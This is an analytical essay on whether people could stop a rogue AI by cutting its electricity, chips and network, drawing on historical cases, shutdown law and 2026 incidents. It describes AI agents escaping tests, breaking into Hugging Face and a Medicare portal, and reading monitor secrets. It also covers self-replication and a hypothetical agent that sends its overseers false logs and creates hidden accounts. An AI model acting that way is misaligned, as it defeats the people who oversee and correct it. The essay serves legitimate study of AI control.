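The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed and that rulers have only opinion to support them. But he added that a Roman emperor could force his unarmed subjects to act against their will as long as he kept the good opinion of his guards. A ruler can depend on millions of people while needing the willing support of only a few thousand, who force the rest to cooperate. An AI could be in the same position if it won over a small group of people who had power over the rest.

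The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a practical theory on these ideas in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He traced a ruler's power to sources such as recognised authority, people's labour and skills, material resources and the ability to punish. All of these require other people's cooperation, so a population can weaken a ruler by refusing to cooperate. Sharp listed 198 methods, including strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience. He did not think this would be easy, because people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest and a sense of duty, and a regime will usually punish those who stop.

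Brian Martin argued in 1989 that Sharp's picture of rulers and subjects fits dictatorships better than markets or bureaucracies, where nearly everyone takes part in the system and power is spread through it. His objection matters here because an economy that ran on AI would look more like a market than a dictatorship. Like Butler's engine driver, engineers could keep the power on because it was their job, without having decided to obey a machine.

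### Suppliers who won

In March 1920, a general strike and officials' refusal to cooperate defeated a military coup in Germany. Troops hostile to the new republic occupied Berlin and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The legal government fled, and Social Democratic leaders and trade unions called a general strike, which cut off Berlin's gas, water and electricity. Senior civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. Kapp needed these people immediately and had nobody to replace them, and they stopped cooperating before he had time to win many of them over. They also had a rival government to support.

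In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, the people who supplied the labour took far longer to win. In the late 1780s roughly half a million enslaved people there grew a large share of the sugar and coffee that Europeans consumed. The planters could produce almost nothing without them, but treated them with extreme cruelty. This dependence did not protect individual enslaved people, because slave traders brought in tens of thousands of new captives a year, so a planter could work people to death and buy others.

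Enslaved people in the north of the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in August 1791, killing planters and burning plantations. Two years later, French officials who needed black soldiers to fight Spain and Britain declared slavery abolished, and the government in Paris confirmed this in 1794. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control. The former slaves fought it because they feared, correctly, that he meant to restore slavery, and yellow fever killed much of the French force. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

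The suppliers won this victory over the people who depended on them through war, not by refusing to work. The war lasted more than twelve years and killed an enormous number of people, and it came after about a century in which the planters had got what they needed by force. A defender of the argument from dependence can fairly say that the planters' position was never secure, but their defeat came too late to help anyone who died on a plantation in 1750.

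### How often mass refusal succeeds

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth started out believing in the logic of armed resistance, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). In the 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and fellow political scientist Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state.

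They drew the nonviolent cases from earlier research and asked specialists to check the list. The violent cases came mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

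When regimes used violence against a campaign, large-scale defections from the security forces more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success. This fits Hume's point about the guards. International sanctions had no measurable effect in the same analysis, so the loss of foreign trade seems to have mattered less than disobedience within the regime. But the article had predicted a link between nonviolent methods and security-force defections, and it found no significant one.

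Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data are probably biased towards success, because a regime may crush a movement before anyone records it as a campaign. The 53% is therefore the success rate of movements that had already become large, and a new movement would have a lower chance of succeeding.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the data to 2019 and finds that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010. The rate for violent campaigns after 2010 was even lower, at 8%. Over the full dataset, 51% of completed nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

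One possible reason is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Recent movements have also relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes and other disobedience. A march can show how many people object, but it doesn't deprive a ruler of anything, as a strike does.

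Researchers have disputed the comparison with violence since spring 2026. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reports that some results in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the book that followed the article, were wrong in ways that favoured nonviolence. It also finds that modest changes to the statistical model alter the results, but it does not conclude that nonviolence fails. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a paper the two wrote in August, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

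How often refusal fails matters more to the argument from dependence than how refusal compares with violence. Rulers in these campaigns depended on their populations for taxes, labour and soldiers, yet even in the most favourable figures they survived or gave only partial concessions in nearly half the cases. That is a good record for unarmed people facing a government, but it would be a poor one for a safety measure that has to work the first time.

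### A cut-off that provoked an attack

In 1941 the United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, and Japan produced very little of its own. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Officials then refused to release the money Japan needed to buy oil, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies also imposed restrictions. These suppliers met most of the conditions for leverage about as well as anyone could. They knew Japan needed them, they acted together, they could easily bear the lost trade, and Japan could not buy enough oil elsewhere.

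Japan had enough oil in storage to last perhaps two years, and less if its navy was fighting. It used up some of that oil every month that negotiations continued, so commanders who expected a war had a reason to start it soon. In December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and invaded South-East Asia, where it later seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the war. Jeffrey Record, in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), stresses that American pressure threatened to destroy Japan's economy and left its leaders, as they saw it, with a choice between war and humiliation. Others point out that Japan was already expanding. On 2 July, before the freeze, its leaders had resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. They could also have tried to get the oil back by giving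 up conquered territory, but they wouldn't accept American terms. Roosevelt may not even have wanted a complete embargo. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that Roosevelt's subordinates had turned a flexible restriction into a total one.

The embargo seems to have set a deadline for leaders who were already willing to fight. The suppliers eventually won the war, partly because American submarines sank many of the tankers bringing oil to Japan. But their leverage did not prevent the attack, and millions of people died in the war.

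Refusing to sell new chips to an AI would resemble this embargo, because the AI could run on its existing chips for a while, as Japan could on its stored oil. Cutting off its electricity would leave it no such reserve, but an AI that learned of the plan beforehand would still have a deadline for acting, as Japan did.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The dependent side usually prevailed when its suppliers were divided and some of them expected to gain by helping. The Jagat Seths wanted to be rid of the nawab, and the Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs. Neither needed to trust their new ally much. By contrast, most of the people who stopped Kapp agreed on what they would not allow, and enslaved people in Saint-Domingue had an overwhelming common interest in ending slavery. The danger from an AI might unite people in this way, unless some of them thought a rival company or country was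 a more urgent threat.

Several differences between conquerors and an AI support the view that dependence would keep an AI in check. Conquerors were the same species as their suppliers and could eat the same food. Spanish soldiers could take maize from almost any village, but an AI could not get advanced chips that way. Developers also build the AI and can test it, retrain it and study copies of it before letting it near anything important, which the Aztecs could not do with Cortés.

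Conquerors also came from societies that their victims couldn't reach. Kokotajlo argues that the three conquests he examines succeeded more or less without support from home, but he concedes that claiming to represent a great kingdom may have been crucial to getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. The East India Company could call on British ships and soldiers. An AI has no distant homeland to reinforce it, although copies in another country might serve some of the same purposes.

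Other differences make the record look too reassuring. La Boétie's tyrant falls because he needs thousands of people to do what he can't do alone, and they might refuse. An AI could fill more of those posts with copies of itself, so it would need fewer people to cooperate. Sympathy might also count for less. Stephan and Chenoweth mention that nonviolent campaigners may have less leverage over opponents who are culturally or linguistically distant from them. A soldier who recognises a neighbour in the crowd may refuse to shoot, but nobody knows whether an AI would be similarly reluctant.

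The human conquerors also needed living subjects to tax and put to work. Their success is evidence that people can lose control to someone who depends on them, but not that whoever takes control would kill them all.

Famous conquests are a selected sample. Kokotajlo responds to the charge of cherry-picking by noting that his three conquerors came from one small part of Europe within a few years of one another, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. That makes pure luck less likely. But when asked at a talk about failed conquerors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, many of them from hunger. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida. He found no rich empire to seize and no allies to feed his men as the Tlaxcalans had fed Cortés's, and only four of the party eventually reached Mexico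 City.

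## Whether people could cut off an AI's electricity, chips and network

The second premise of the argument from dependence is that people could withhold what an AI needs. If every supplier refused to serve it, the AI would stop, just as Narváez's men went hungry once nobody would feed them. But how soon it stopped would depend on what the suppliers withheld, so the premise has to be checked separately for each resource.

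| What people withhold | Who could do it | When it takes effect | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity inside the building | The data centre's operator | At once | An operator who refuses, or copies elsewhere |
| Electricity from the grid | The utility or grid operator | When backup supplies run out, perhaps days later | Batteries, generators and private power plants |
| Network access | The operator, or the firms whose cables reach the site | At once, but only where they cut it | Connections they miss, or copies elsewhere |
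| New chips | A few chip designers and manufacturers | Over years | Installed chips, stockpiles and smuggling |
| Permission for chips to run (a proposal) | Whoever issues the licences | When the current licence expires | Unlicensed chips, tampering and stolen keys |

### Electricity

Chips store almost no energy, so an AI stops as soon as its chips lose power. Customers pay data centres for an uninterrupted supply. When the grid fails, batteries take over within a fraction of a second and usually last for some minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The generators commonly have enough fuel on site for a day or two, and lorries can bring more. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own supplies, cutting demand on the grid by some 1,500 megawatts within moments.

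Electricity companies are badly placed to shut down an AI by cutting its power. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They conclude that cutting grid power is a weak backstop at best.

Someone inside the building can act much faster. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires, which cuts power from the grid, the batteries and the generators. People have pressed these buttons by accident often enough that designers now tend to leave them out where the rules allow. Where there is no button, staff can still open the circuit breakers by hand.

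Some AI sites also have their own power plants. Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas turbines for its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, because the grid couldn't supply enough power soon enough, and other developers have since built gas plants beside their sites. A utility can't cut off a customer that generates its own electricity. But most gas turbines burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, so whoever controls the pipeline could stop them by closing a valve. A nuclear plant would be harder to stop this way, since it refuels only every 18 to 24 months, and solar panels with batteries need no fuel.

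### The network

An AI that loses its network connection can go on calculating, but it can't send its results to anyone or control other machines. Cutting the network does less than cutting the power, which can be an advantage because it leaves the system intact for investigators to study, and operators can reconnect it if the cut was a mistake.

The operator of a data centre can unplug the fibre-optic cables that enter the building. Isolating the building without the operator's help is much harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that outsiders would have to reach many private companies, and that one missed connection could keep the AI online.

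Egypt's government tried to disconnect the country from the internet during the protests of January 2011. Most Egyptian providers went offline within about an hour, but a smaller one, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for about three more days. Egypt's experience shows that a determined government can cut off most of a country very quickly but may not cut off all of it.

People have to cut off an AI where it is running, which may be far from where it is doing harm. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently admitted that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and breached other companies. If an agent breaks into a distant company's computers while its weights stay on its developer's chips, the developer can still stop it by shutting down those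 chips. That won't stop a copy running on somebody else's server if the agent has copied its weights there.

### New chips

Because so few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips, a government with influence over one of them can affect buyers everywhere. In October 2022 the United States used this influence to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Its rules also covered many products that foreign firms made with American technology.

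The restrictions made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, who still released strong models. They had stockpiled chips, bought weaker versions designed to comply with the rules, rented computing power abroad, and bought smuggled chips. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range shows that nobody keeps good track of chips after they are sold. A rogue AI would probably find evasion harder than Chinese firms did because it would lack a friendly government and a large domestic market, but it would need far fewer chips than a national industry.

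Even a perfectly enforced ban on chip sales would take years to reduce what an AI could do, because when the stock of chips has been growing quickly, much of it is new. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and each chip lasts six years. At least half of the chips in use at any moment would then be less than a year old. If sales stopped tomorrow, those chips would last at least five more years.

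The only quick effect of a ban would be to stop the stock of chips from growing. That could matter a great deal if an AI needed more hardware to train a stronger successor, but it would do little about an AI that was already dangerous on the chips it had.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Some researchers want to make the chip lever faster by building chips that stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. James Petrie described one such design in a 2024 paper on "offline licensing". It is offline because the chip can check a licence without connecting to the internet. The basic procedure is:

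1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a way of recognising the regulator's digital signature.
2. The regulator signs a licence that allows one particular chip to do a certain amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip refuses to continue until it receives another.

Such a system would deliberately make AIs dependent on people. With an ordinary cut-off, an AI keeps running until somebody finds it and acts, but a licensed chip stops unless somebody renews its licence. The regulator would not need to find a stolen or hidden chip, because its licence would expire anyway.

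How quickly people could cut off a chip depends on how long its licence lasts. If licences lasted 30 days and people decided to stop renewing them at a random moment, a chip would run for another 15 days on average. Daily licences would make the cut-off much faster, but then a short failure at the licensing office could shut down hospitals and banks.

A weakness of licensing is that most chips now in use don't have it. Petrie thought some existing chips could get a version through an update to their built-in software, and that public documents suggested Nvidia's H100 had the necessary security features. Owners would still have to install the update, and those with something to hide would have a reason to refuse.

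Petrie also accepted that attackers with physical access could defeat a version that relied on software alone. He thought they might need expensive equipment and would struggle to do it on thousands of chips. This is reassuring about training, which needs thousands of chips, but less so about running a finished model, since eight chips might be enough.

The regulator's signing key would be another weak point. A thief, particularly an AI that was good at breaking into computers, could copy it and issue endless licences. Nvidia objects to kill switches in chips altogether. In a 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, called them a gift to hackers, since an attacker could use the same mechanism to disable everyone's machines. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but the objection is serious, because a licence that can reliably stop a rogue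 AI could also stop much of the economy if the wrong person controlled it.

### The case that a cut-off would work

People could stop today's most capable AI systems quite easily if they acted while those systems were running only where their developers had put them. Each data centre has an owner and staff who know how to cut its power. The sites are also hard to hide, because a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs large power lines, building permits and rows of cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI identifies the biggest ones from permits and satellite photographs, and estimates their power use partly from the visible cooling units.

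The developer can usually stop a model by shutting down the software, without cutting off its electricity, chips or network. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal guide for businesses, says that disconnecting users or closing the data centre would be effective because nearly all AI systems run in third-party data centres. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) is less optimistic, noting that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several sites. But a developer that pays for those sites has a list of them, so a shutdown would take more work but the AI would not be hard to find.

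A cut-off could also help a lot without reaching every copy. The few slow copies left after the big sites closed would earn less, discover less and have more trouble defending themselves. Defenders of the argument from dependence can reasonably say that critics demand a complete cut-off when a large reduction might be enough to prevent disaster.

Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. They put it at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

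1. The developer or the firm using the AI detects the problem. This fails if the AI hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely.
2. They disconnect it and cancel its passwords, which fails if it has accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies on hardware that the developer doesn't control would survive.
4. The operator shuts down the data centre, unless the operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised. A court could compel an unwilling operator, but that takes time.
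5. The authorities make network companies disconnect the site. They may miss a connection, and their legal powers are doubtful.
6. The utility cuts the grid supply, which fails if the site has backup power or the AI has moved abroad.

Their example is a medium-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it labels as consulting fees. The second response fails because the agent has created accounts for itself that nobody has listed. The third fails because the original developer has no control over the adapted version. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent has been sending it false logs.

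If six safeguards each failed half the time, and their failures were independent, all six would fail together only once in 64 attempts. This calculation is sound for accidents, but Colgan and colleagues argue that the failures would not be independent if a capable AI were causing them. The AI could work on every safeguard at once, and could make several fail by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, or by attacking the computer systems they would use to carry out an order to cut it off.

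### Who may order a shutdown

Owners can switch off their own machines without legal permission, but a difficulty arises when they won't or can't. Colgan and colleagues think that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI quickly, and that the government would in practice have to go to court. Existing emergency laws were written for other purposes. For example, the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but it is unclear whether a runaway AI would count.

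Governments have nevertheless forced AI models offline. In 2026 the United States used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate them from American users, so it disabled access for everyone, as Mondaq reports. An official letter was enough because Anthropic complied and was able to shut the models down. But the order was meant to keep dangerous people from using the models, and it would have had less effect on a model that had left Anthropic's control.

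Britain has comparable powers under its Export Control Act 2002, but these mainly concern transfers out of the country. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power is backed by fines and covers what companies put on the market, not the electricity supply.

Legislators in several places have proposed more direct powers. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it but the government had not endorsed it. The amendment would make data centres install the necessary equipment and practise using it regularly, which would solve some of the practical problems. The government would have to give operators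 as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge a decision in the High Court. These are sensible protections against mistaken or abusive orders, but they would also delay correct ones and might warn the AI. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July 2026. It would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that threatened catastrophic damage, and would also let the Department of Homeland Security act. Other bills followed in September, including the AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of that name, and that it could be months before any became law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a smaller step on 18 September by asking a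 panel of experts to consider a kill switch. About two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill requiring one, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026).

New powers would still leave some basic questions unsettled. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) say it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Spending time on these questions during a crisis could therefore be dangerous.

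In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players later learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were taking over factories. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants thought the government had little ability to shut down the machines under attack, such as robots, vehicles and water systems. They wanted a list of what to unplug first, and thought suspect data centres were worth isolating whoever the attacker was. The exercises record what informed people believed after two hours with an invented scenario, so they are better evidence of missing plans than of what a shutdown would achieve.

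### An AI copied to many places

All of these methods become harder if an AI has copied itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models have the skills to do this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The report found no evidence that models had tried to replicate without being asked to.

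AISI tests separate component tasks, such as obtaining computing power, in a closed environment with simulated payment firms and cloud providers, so these figures don't mean that 60% of escape attempts would succeed. A model that passed every task might still fail to combine them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". They had particular trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. The tests covered models released up to October 2025, and later models are considerably more capable, so the judgement may already be too reassuring.

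Whether suppliers could eliminate a spreading AI depends on whether they find copies faster than it makes them. Suppose that each copy produces r new copies a week, and that people then find and stop a fraction f of the total. Each week, the number of copies is multiplied by:

(1 + r) × (1 − f)

The number of copies shrinks only if the share people find each week is greater than r/(1 + r), where r is the average number of new copies each copy makes in a week. If the copies double every week, people have to find more than half of them every week. Finding 60% a week would reduce 1,000 copies to less than one in about 31 weeks. At 40%, ten copies would grow to more than 1,000 in 26 weeks. If only one copy in ten reproduced each week, finding about 9% a week would stop the growth.

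This sketch leaves out the factors that would probably decide the result. A large model needs a powerful server, and owners tend to notice when someone else is using theirs, which would limit how fast the AI spread. But people would find the careless copies first, so the fraction they found might fall as the search went on.

Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that a shutdown would mean finding AI everywhere, including on phones and laptops. That exaggerates the problem today, because a phone can't hold the largest models. It may become less of an exaggeration as developers keep getting the same ability out of smaller models.

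### Extreme measures against a worldwide AI

The most detailed study of the worst case is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer assumes that the AI is spreading around the world, is about to cause a catastrophe, and can survive without human maintainers. Because such an AI has largely stopped depending on people, the study's pessimistic findings are weak evidence about an AI that still needs them.

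He examines three measures that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres.

The most violent way to cut off an AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Near its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. Buildings weaken the pulse, though. Metal walls without windows reduce the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better protected buildings. The electricity grid, with its long wires, would probably be damaged more than the servers.

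Vermeer also estimates that the pulse from one explosion would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take about 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first one for an attack and fire back. Even if they did not, the pulses would have to hurt the AI more than they hurt the people fighting it, who would have lost their own power and communications.

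A second option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to make the main network companies withdraw the routing information that directs data, as Egypt's providers did in 2011. It would need control of nearly all of the largest companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Another method would be to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine based in the United States and the rest in friendly countries, run its 13 root servers. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. An AI could get around this by using the numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

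Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Some data would still get through by other routes, including satellites and private cables. Whichever method they used, people would then have to find the AI without the internet, while it kept running on the machines it had already reached.

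The third option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up the processing power, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find the rogue system and delete it. The hunters could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have only the computing power it could steal. But nobody has built either tool, and a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

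Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so it is essential to prevent that spread. He is more hopeful about measures that countries and companies prepare together in advance, because these would allow many local shutdowns instead of one enormous one. Where people know which machines to target, he expects cutting power to a data centre or region to be better than using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

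## Whether people would notice in time and choose to do it

An off switch protects people only if they use it, which requires them to notice that an AI system is dangerous, identify the system, and accept the losses from stopping it. In 2026 several AI systems did things their developers had not intended, and some developers stopped work in response. These cases suggest that developers will stop some work when the danger is plain and the losses are moderate, but may learn of the danger weeks too late.

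### When a cut-off is worth its cost

People who suspect that an AI is dangerous will rarely have proof, so they have to decide how much suspicion is enough. A simple rule uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the AI will cause a disaster if it keeps running.
- L is the loss the disaster would cause.
- s is the chance that a cut-off would prevent it.
- C is the cost of the cut-off, which people pay even if the AI turns out to be harmless.

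On average, a cut-off saves p × L × s. It is worth its cost if that is more than C, which means:

p > C/(L × s)

The figures below are illustrative and assume a disaster that would cost $1 trillion.

| Cost of the cut-off (C) | Chance that it works (s) | Probability of disaster needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.9 | 0.11% |
| $1 billion | 0.3 | 0.33% |
| $500 billion | 0.9 | 56% |
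| $500 billion | 0.3 | 167% |

In the first row, people should cut off the AI if they think the chance of disaster is more than about 1 in 900. In the last row, the threshold is above 100%, so no evidence would justify a cut-off on these terms. Even if the disaster were certain, the cut-off would cost $500 billion and save an average of $300 billion.

The threshold also depends on the size of the disaster. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, the threshold in the last row falls to 1.7%. Anyone who thinks an AI might kill everyone should therefore act on much weaker evidence. But people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about L as well as p, so they could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

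A cut-off is more likely to succeed if the model runs only in its developer's data centres than if the developer has published the weights, because people would fail to find many of the downloaded copies.

The rule treats stopping as a single decision, but people can also stop an AI for a day, investigate, and turn it back on. A short pause is far less disruptive than a permanent shutdown, so a weaker suspicion can justify it. Leaving the AI running while they look for better evidence avoids any interruption, but s could fall in the meantime if the AI is spreading.

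### Relying on an AI makes it costlier to stop

As in the bargaining example, people lose more from a break with an AI once they have reorganised their work around it and let their own skills lapse. These losses raise C in the threshold rule, and they can grow faster than the number of tasks the AI does. For example, a hospital that loses its AI can borrow staff from a neighbouring hospital, but not if that hospital has lost the same AI.

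A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 gives a rough idea of the sums involved. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. That is five times the cost in the table's first row, and it came from one product that does a fairly narrow job.

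Governments have reasons to encourage reliance on AI. RAND (2026) describes national competition over AI as five races, including one to adopt it throughout the economy. A country that won this race would probably be richer, but it would also lose more from a general shutdown.

People may come to need AI to protect them from other AI. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If that happens, shutting off every advanced system would disable the defending models along with the attacking one. People could still shut down one developer's model and keep another's running if they had not relied on a single supplier.

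People would probably accept enormous losses to survive if they were sure that survival was at stake, which supports the argument from dependence. But the prospect of such losses makes them wait until they are sure, and by then cutting off the AI may no longer work.

### How long it took people to notice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The on-call staff investigated the alarm and decided that they did not need to stop the test.

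The attack began 12 days later. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose they were.

Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes what happened next. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack's effects, apparently without suspecting its own agents. It found an intrusion in its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

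The other case took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had noted the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tips from the public.

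The agency's staff opened the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in. They rated the impact low, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

| | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents act | 9–13 July | 19 June |
| The organisation they broke into finds out | By 16 July | 11 September |
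| OpenAI finds out | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face noticed an attack on its systems within days, but Australian officials did not know about theirs until OpenAI told them. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records.

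Other developers were also slow to discover or disclose break-ins by their models. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this on 18 September after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this case alongside incidents at Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into three organisations only when staff reviewed 141,000 past test runs.

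None of this shows that an AI was trying to take over. OpenAI says the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete a test. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might be even harder to find, so detection could take longer in a serious case than it did in these cases. But developers were running many of these systems without the normal safeguards they would use in a product.

Detection has also improved since July. OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the system automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a human, according to Fortune (2026). In June, OpenAI's agents kept running because staff did not choose to stop them. Now a flagged run stops unless somebody decides it is safe, so stopping it no longer depends on a tired employee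 being willing to interrupt expensive work.

Automatic alarms are useful only if the AI cannot interfere with them. In July, OpenAI's agents were able to read passwords and other secrets from the company's systems, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, later reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards and in October reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

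Warnings may also become routine. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. RAND thinks damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If so, staff will have to recognise a critical incident among many less serious ones.

### Working out what is responsible

Even after people notice an attack, they may not know what to switch off. RAND's exercises on a "robot insurgency" show how much this uncertainty can affect a government's choices. The 50 players, split into four groups, were 17 current or former government officials, some of them very senior, and 33 analysts. Only one group consisted entirely of officials.

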